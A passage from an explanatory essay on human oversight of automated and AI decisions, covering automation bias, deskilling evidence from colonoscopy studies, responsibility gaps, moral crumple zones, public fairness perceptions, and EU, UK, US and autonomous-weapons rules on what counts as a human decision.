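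This result is promising, but the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they all share. If all the models had learned the same outdated treatment, the light would be green even though the doctor needed a warning. Too many false warnings are also a problem, as *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

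Any remedy that makes reviewers more suspicious may also make them reject good advice. Suppose a stern warning had made Chanda's doctors treat every answer from CORA as they treated those without supporting citations. In the 171 cases where the doctors first answered wrongly and CORA's advice was right, they would have adopted it about 58 times instead of 110. In the 48 cases where they first answered correctly and CORA's advice was wrong, they would have adopted it about 4 times instead of 17. The warning would have prevented about 13 mistakes but also about 52 corrections, though these rates might not carry over to a real warning. An office that measured only how often its staff resisted bad advice would count such a change as a success.

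Planted errors can measure both kinds of failure. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The welfare office could similarly plant invented claims, some with wrong flags and others with fraud that the program had missed. It should also include claims that the program got right, to see whether caseworkers have started rejecting everything. The planted cases take time away from real ones, and staff who learn to recognise them will pass the test without becoming more careful. In the mammography experiment and the two ChatGPT trials, the researchers made 30 to 50 per cent of the advice in the test cases wrong, much more than most offices would tolerate, so these results are a poor guide to vigilance when errors are rare.

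### Skill after months and years

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could find the right answer if she looked. That ability may fade if she seldom works without the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

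Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies' experience, at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses this study. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If the AI caused this, the doctors became noticeably worse at working without it within months.

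The study was observational and did not randomly assign centres to adopt AI, so changes in patients or workload could have contributed to the result. The doctors may also have kept their skill but changed their habits. In a separate study, Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was helping them look for growths. A doctor used to waiting for AI to draw a box on the screen might search less actively without it, but might recover quickly once she notices this.

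*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies over three periods: before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

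| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

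The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval included a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, and six of the 13 doctors did worse in that period than in the first. An office that uses AI every day is also more like the Polish centres than like a clinic that has switched it off.

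Learners may be affected differently from experts. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could explain this. It is still plausible that learners benefit from a system that keeps showing them what they have overlooked, and that experts have less to gain because they already know what to look for.

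### Moral skill

Finding growths takes perceptual skill, but many reviewers must also decide what would be fair or excessive. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014) argues that the ability to make such judgements can decay too. She builds on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom through experience, and understands moral skill as the practised ability to see what matters in a situation and respond well. Good character requires more than this skill, since someone can have it and fail to use it, but good intentions achieve little without it.

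People develop moral skill by repeatedly facing real situations and seeing how their responses turn out. If machines handle those situations, people get less practice, and Vallor concludes that they may become less able to develop practical wisdom. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. She thinks technology could also improve moral skill, so decline is not inevitable, but she doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour improvement.

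The argument is most convincing for skills specific to a caseworker's job, since she gets plenty of moral practice at home. At work she has to tell an evasive claimant from a frightened one, and recognise when a rule would treat two similar families differently. A new caseworker who had only confirmed the program's recommendations would have had little chance to learn either skill.

Evidence for this kind of decline is still mostly indirect. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, applies Vallor's idea to AI that makes decisions for people, but this is also a prediction. Nobody seems to have tested the same officials' moral decisions before and after years of work with AI. Such a test would be difficult because nothing can confirm that a decision was fair in the way a laboratory can confirm an adenoma. Researchers could at least give caseworkers files without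 AI recommendations every year and record whether they still asked about a claimant's family or noticed unusual hardship. Until then, the colonoscopy studies make Vallor's prediction more plausible only by analogy.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. Suppose the welfare office closes its telephone line and dismisses its investigators because the program has made them seem unnecessary. A caseworker with excellent moral sense could still suspect that the woman had an innocent explanation, but nobody would be available to find out, and training the caseworker would not change that.

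In both accounts, an office can keep its promise that humans make the final decision while its staff become less able to make that decision well. The rule and the button on the screen stay the same, and the caseworker may believe that she could overrule the program when necessary. To keep her able to decide well, the office has to give her practice. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control to people from time to time helps prevent poor monitoring. It is less certain that this also preserves skill over several years.

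Practice on real cases could harm claimants. If the program decides about 90 per cent of claims correctly and the caseworker about 75 per cent, letting her decide 100 claims alone would cause about 15 extra mistakes. The office could avoid most of that harm by having her record her decision first, then showing her the program's answer and investigating every disagreement before anything took effect. It would also learn each year how accurate she was without the program. At 20 minutes a claim, she would spend about 33 hours on the 100 claims, not counting the investigations.

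## Why a human should answer for the decision

In the earlier example of 1,000 disputed claims, requiring the caseworker to decide for herself instead of following the more accurate fraud program would cause 150 more mistakes, some of which would leave honest people without money for rent. Anyone who supports this requirement needs a reason other than accuracy. People usually argue that somebody must be responsible for the decision, that the office owes the claimant an answer, that equals should judge one another, or that a machine's decision offends human dignity.

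### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. Matthias argued that nobody meets this condition when a machine keeps learning while in use, because its makers cannot predict what it will learn and its operators cannot correct it in time. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm they do.

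Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, and he considered three candidates. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned the army that the weapon could pick wrong targets, and an autonomous weapon is meant to make choices its programmers did not foresee. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the target, so blaming her becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

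One reply is that people control the choice to use an unpredictable machine, even if they do not control what it does. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot know which child it will bite, but he is still to blame. A commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a town is reckless in the same way, and so is a manager who lets an untested program stop people's rent money. Designers can also be negligent, for example if they hide a known fault.

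This reply doesn't cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care. Suppose a well-tested weapon mistakes a target once in 10,000 uses, and that one time it hits an ambulance. In "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such weapons to other engineered products. A regulator decides how much failure to tolerate, engineers build to that standard, and users stay within the limits. If a failure still occurs, perhaps nobody is to blame, but they think the important question is whether the arrangement distributed the risk fairly. A careful surgeon whose patient dies may also be blameless, so this kind of harm is not unique to learning machines.

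Blame is also only one part of responsibility. When payments are wrongly stopped, somebody must explain what happened, pay the arrears and correct the program. An institution can accept those duties in advance without admitting that any employee was at fault. This works well for the woman whose payments stopped because she used her sister's account, but less well for the family of somebody killed, who may want a person to have understood the risk to their relative and to admit having taken it.

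The argument from responsibility therefore supports naming someone, perhaps the head of the office, who has the power to stop the system and must answer for what it does. This should be settled before the system goes into use. The argument does not show that a caseworker has to decide each claim. Human decisions can also leave no one clearly responsible, for example when several reviewers rely on the same outdated record, as apparently happened before the Minab strike.

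### The moral crumple zone

A person placed alongside a machine can be blamed for a failure they had no control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

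One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was shut, but it registered only that the system had sent the signal to shut it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them.

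In other cases, the operator deserves some of the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. American crash investigators also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control because she could have watched the road, but the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly and was better placed to fix that problem.

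The welfare office could create a crumple zone by making a caseworker approve 300 flags a day without time to check them. Since 73 per cent of flagged claims are honest, she would wrongly stop about 219 people's money each day, every time under her own name. The supplier could then say that its program only gave advice, and the office could discipline her and keep using the program, whereas without her a journalist or a court would ask why the program was so often wrong.

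The official suffers unfair blame, and the claimants may be worse off too. If an inquiry concludes only that she made an error, the program stays the same and will flag the next honest claimant who shares a relative's account. A tribunal may also be slower to intervene if it believes that an official weighed the evidence. The office added her to protect claimants from injustice, but her presence makes it harder to find and correct. Davidovic fears a similar problem when commanders approve targets that an AI agent has selected.

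Ben Green makes this a general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. People could still make decisions, but an office could not count the caseworker as a safeguard until it had shown that someone with her workload catches mistakes.

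A fair office would blame her in proportion to what she could have done. It would ask what the screen showed her, how long she had, and what happened to colleagues who overrode the program. If she had the bank's letter and an hour to read it, she should answer for ignoring it.

### Reasons, a hearing and a second look

Even when nobody is to blame, the woman can reasonably expect the office to answer her. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the law professors Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia discuss two accounts of why. Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because people take part in it by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. On this account, no adjudication has taken place if the decision-maker cannot respond to reasons. Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedures show respect by treating people as having a view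 of their own about how a rule applies to them.

These accounts suggest that the office owes her reasons for the decision, a hearing, and a real possibility that it will reconsider. An institution could provide much of this without having a person make the original decision.

A simple program can give an exact reason, such as that another claimant uses the same account. With a complex learned model, the office may have only an approximate explanation produced afterwards. People's stated reasons can also differ from their real ones. An auditor can run the same case through a program twice, changing the defendant's race, in seconds. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a judge this way.

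But an explanation of how the program reached its score does not justify stopping someone's money. The woman may accept that shared accounts often go with fraud and still ask why the office acts on a 27 per cent chance of it. That question is for the people who chose the threshold. They can publish their reasons once, for everyone, and a court can examine those reasons.

A system could give the claimant a hearing by telephoning her, asking about the account and considering her answer. The office should then check that answers can change the result by running the same claim with and without the bank's letter. A claimant has had no hearing if the payment will stop whatever she says, whether she speaks to a machine or to a caseworker whose manual leaves no choice.

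Reconsideration is harder to automate. Running the program again on the same file will usually produce the same answer, and a second program trained on similar records may share the first one's mistakes. New evidence can help, but the woman might accept all the facts and argue that the rule is wrong, because banks close poor people's accounts and the office then punishes them for finding another way to be paid. A language model could follow this argument and write a good reply, but changing the rule would be making policy, and no legislature has given the model the interpretive authority to do that. She needs to be able to reach someone who has that authority.

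In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, retells a case that shows why a human should answer for the decision. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed a person to investigate the error, but it is less clear whether she also needed one to make the first decision. Huq argues that disputes about human decisions are really about when people take part, since people build and deploy every such system.

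A machine's admission of fault means nothing, because the machine has nothing to lose. The office can apologise for a decision that no employee made, as companies do for defective products, but it would then have to show that it had changed something.

### Judging and being judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on grounds of equality. They want a defence that will still hold as machines improve, and they expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to weaken. They hold that in a democracy, those who make decisions should also be open to the effects of such decisions, so that there is a meaningful sense in which the decision-maker and the person affected could have changed places. They call this role-reversibility.

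Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict today could be a defendant next year, judged by jurors like herself. She can imagine herself in the accused's place, and the verdict becomes something that citizens impose on themselves. A machine doesn't run the risk of becoming a defendant, so they half-jokingly conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants.

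Their later *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) calls this a reason of principle that would hold even if machines became better than humans in every measurable respect. It adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that a humane legal system depends on mercy, which nobody could automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends by other means. Human judges who could never be judged themselves might become arrogant or favour their own class. A machine with no class to favour may not need the same restraint. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that being judged by an equal is valuable in itself. The two sides seem to disagree on this point, and no experiment could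 settle it.

In practice, role reversal is often only a remote possibility. A judge with a secure job is very unlikely to stand trial for stealing food, and a caseworker's manager may never need housing benefit. If the argument requires only a remote chance of role reversal, that chance probably doesn't produce much fellow feeling. If it requires a substantial chance, many human officials don't qualify. Jurors qualify more easily because courts draw them from the same population as the accused, so the argument supports the use of juries better than it supports the use of officials.

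This argument also supports a reform that keeps the decision automated. The people who chose the fraud program's threshold could submit their own tax and expense claims to a program with the same error rates. They would then be subject to the rule they had made, though nobody would meet the claimant face to face.

Mercy also has drawbacks. It is discretionary, so it may go to people who remind the official of herself, and the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. An office could limit this by letting caseworkers override the program only in the claimant's favour, so that they could continue a payment out of compassion but not stop one on a hunch. This would let some fraud through, and favouritism could still decide who benefited.

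### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: the accuracy of decisions across the population, people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to reason about individuals, and harmful effects on others. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He would instead limit machine decisions according to what the technology can do. Machines suit decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data, such as welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but they are unsuited to many of the questions that courts now settle at trial.

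For decisions suited to machines, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. This could help the woman in a way that a right to a human decision might not. If a court found that the program flagged far too many honest people who share an account with a relative, the office would have to correct the program for all of them, including those who never complained.

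His example of what people can lose by insisting that a human decide is the replacement of water pipes in Flint, Michigan. The city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, it went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had reasons for distrust that the hit rate doesn't capture, but each wasted excavation left less money for houses with dangerous pipes.

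An individual appeal to a human can also make matters worse. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay for Psyche, Huq imagines mostly wealthy parents objecting to their children's correct but low grades, and flawed human reviewers raising them. As an invented example, suppose 200 students appeal, 20 of whom have grades that really are too low. The reviewers correct 15 of those but also raise 27 of the 180 correct grades. There are now 12 more wrong grades than before the appeals, and most of the benefit has gone to families who know how to complain. Huq therefore wants reviews to examine the program's overall performance as well as single cases.

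In statistics, scores are calibrated if they match the real frequencies. If 2 per cent of an office's claims are fraudulent, a program that gave every claim a score of 2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. An enforceable right would also have to specify how well the program must separate honest claims from fraudulent ones, and for which groups of people.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes Huq's argument to support a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that start from how bad people are at deciding, saying that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair warning against comparing people and machines only on what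 is easy to count. Anyone who relies on it to defend human decisions must still show that officials attend to those considerations in the kind of decision at issue.

Even a good program will sometimes be wrong about an individual, so Huq's right and a right to be heard meet different needs. The program's excellent record is little comfort to a woman whose payments have stopped. An office can audit its program and also answer her letter. The two compete mainly for staff, since an office with ten investigators has to decide how many will examine the program and how many will talk to claimants.

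### Dignity

Some critics hold that a machine's decision to kill or punish wrongs a person even if a human would have reached the same outcome. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they have no morality and are not mortal. On this view, killing someone, even lawfully, requires recognising that a human life is at stake, which a machine cannot do. It treats the person as an object that matches a description, and the person has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

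The obvious objection is that many killings by humans fail the same test. A gunner who fires at coordinates 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it gives no thought to the people on it. If respect means paying attention to the person, this officer shows no more respect than a machine does, and requiring his approval does not protect the target's dignity.

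A defender of the dignity argument can accept this and condemn careless human killing too. But the argument then supports human decision-makers only where they will be attentive. The defender can instead say that the officer at least had the capacity to recognise a human life and failed to use it, which gives the family someone to reproach. But an unused capacity hardly seems a form of respect for the man who died, so this version of the argument seems to rest on answerability after all.

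In "Robots and Respect" (2016), Sparrow argues that sending machines to kill an enemy can express contempt for him, as if he were vermin. Whether it does depends partly on how the army behaves. An army that used machines because they hit fewer bystanders, and stopped using them when they did not, would express something very different. A family living beside a barracks would have good reason to prefer the weapon less likely to kill them, and anyone who denies them that protection for the sake of dignity should be able to justify that choice to them.

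The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when the state punishes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's condemnation as well as causing hardship. A program can calculate a sentence of eight years, but it is not a member of the community and has no resentment or disapproval to express. Small penalties hardly need a human to express condemnation, and few drivers feel degraded by an automatic speeding fine. Somebody sentenced to eight years in prison has a stronger claim to hear from another person what he did and why it deserves that punishment. A judge who reads out a computed sentence without thinking about it does not give him that explanation, because she has formed no view of what he did.

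### What people say is fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether ordinary people find human judges fairer than algorithms. They recruited participants to resemble the American population and gave them short stories in which a decision went against a man. An arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail on a drugs charge, or he received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how the decision was made. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

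| Change in the average rating | First experiment (1,710 people, all three stories) | Second experiment (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated human judges as fairer by about half a point. The gap was not detectably larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. A hearing also raised the algorithm's ratings, although John had only spoken to a computer that transcribed his words. In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both was rated fairer than either.

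The researchers also estimated what explained the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and whether John felt able to put his case for only 2 per cent. This suggests that people might accept algorithms once they believe them to be accurate. However, the method assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge they cannot verify. The stories had already described both kinds of decision-maker as highly accurate, so telling people that the machine was accurate evidently did not remove their doubts.

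These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and the participants were judging a stranger's case. Later studies have mostly found the same gap. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026), Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach found it in decisions about refugees, daycare places and university admissions. They also found that the procedures seemed fairer when the reasons given were specific enough to the individual.

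People do not always prefer a human, though. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributing money in which more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm to decide. They then rated humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interests and their ideas of a fair division, so people may not keep their preference for one kind of decision-maker once they see the result.

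Most offices use a mixture of the two. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed procedure with 7,651 people. A human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, which eliminated the fairness gap even when the human barely examined the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people viewed mixed decisions much as they viewed human ones. But in a second experiment presented at the same conference, 224 participants rated mixed procedures below both human and fully automated ones.

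The researchers who ran the larger experiment warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. An office could satisfy most of the public at low cost by having a caseworker spend a few seconds reviewing the program's decision on each claim. She would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little chance to catch.

Perceived fairness matters. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and a government that ignored widespread distrust of its courts would be foolish and undemocratic. But the ratings measure what people believe about a procedure, and those beliefs can be wrong. Participants who read that a computer would assess John's credibility and emotions rated the hearing more favourably for it, even though real systems may be unable to do this. Majorities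 have also been content with courts that treated minorities badly.

The office's right to stop the woman's payments depends on whether the law allows it, whether the reasons she receives are the real ones, and whether her evidence could have changed the result. Those participants could not observe any of this. To check whether evidence could change the result, the office could count how many claimants who sent in a bank letter got their money back, and how many of the others should have.

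## What the law counts as a human decision

Whether a welfare office may lawfully stop a claimant's payments can depend on whether a caseworker or a program made the decision. If clicking "approve" were enough to make a decision human, an office could escape the rules on automated decisions by hiring someone to click. Lawmakers and courts have therefore had to work out what else to require, and their tests differ in how much authority, competence, information and time the person must have.

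### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

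In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities limited what counts as human involvement in a decision. It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still "solely" automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's part was little more than symbolic.

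In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA scored how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

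This test depends on how much the score influences the outcome, so a loan officer's good training and full authority to depart from the score might not matter if she never departs from it. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. That proposal is separate from the July 2026 law amending the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence.

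Article 14 of the AI Act governs how suppliers design high-risk systems, and does not determine whether a decision counts as human. Suppliers must design these systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so that the person overseeing one can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

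Suppliers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for uses such as benefits decisions to 2 December 2027, so until then the GDPR is the main EU-level constraint on a welfare office.

### The United Kingdom

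The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or health. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act.

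The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations may make most of them if they inform the people affected, let those people respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office gives more detail about reviewers in its guidance on AI, although it wrote that guidance for the older Article 22. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it along with other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A manager who wants to rely on human involvement therefore needs a record of what the reviewers did, beyond their approvals.

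### American courts, doctors and employers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but courts and states have made rules for particular decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, who received six years in prison after the judge saw his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program's developer kept the calculation secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score.

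The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must include a warning about its limits, including that it describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk.

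A judge could appear to satisfy this test by following the score and then writing reasons that would have supported the same sentence without it, much as Cox's Judge Mann publishes reasons for a decision made by coin toss. An appeal court can check whether the reasons support the sentence, but it can't easily tell whether the judge relied on them to reach it.

California's rule for health insurers is more demanding. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. California also limits how long insurers may take to make these decisions, but it sets no minimum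 time for examining a file.

In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Such a ban raises the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22, since a manager's signature might be enough to show that AI did not decide alone. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have addressed this by requiring employers who relied primarily on software to appoint a human reviewer to gather and examine other relevant information about the worker.

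### Weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to ensure that the people using a weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. A person does not have to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from its 2012 directive without clarifying it.

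The directive is more specific about equipment and approvals. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks are exempt from these approvals.

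On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Liang (2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, gives a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. The 2023 text remains the policy until the Pentagon issues a new one. A Senate committee has drafted a bill that would keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific duties, such as recording the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considers the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

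The Pentagon has revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

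A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of an agreement on weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The chair's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates disagreed about when a person has to exercise this judgement and control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked them whether a person could do so indirectly, before the weapon selects its target.

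By the summer of 2026, the draft explained the idea in some detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four components:

- A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, so that a person could assess whether its use was lawful and ethical.
- Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
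- Only a human could change the targets or the mission.
- People could deactivate the weapon.

The group adopted its report on 4 September, but some states regretted that material had been dropped from it. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and France listed limits on a system's power to change its own mission among the missing elements. Turkey had already stated for the record, according to another United Nations transcript, that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control.

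The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that go further than requiring human control. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC proposes this limit because other targets can change status. For example, a bus that carried soldiers may be carrying only civilians when the weapon strikes. The limit would reduce how much a commander has to judge in advance about things she cannot foresee.

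Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States asked for more time to clarify how existing law applies, and suggested specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The case for flexibility is reasonable, because intercepting a missile at sea differs greatly from attacking a vehicle in a town. But if each state defines human control for itself, other states will find it hard to show that a state has failed to exercise any.

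Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that, before the Review Conference of November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) gives their opposition to a binding instrument as the main reason for the deadlock.

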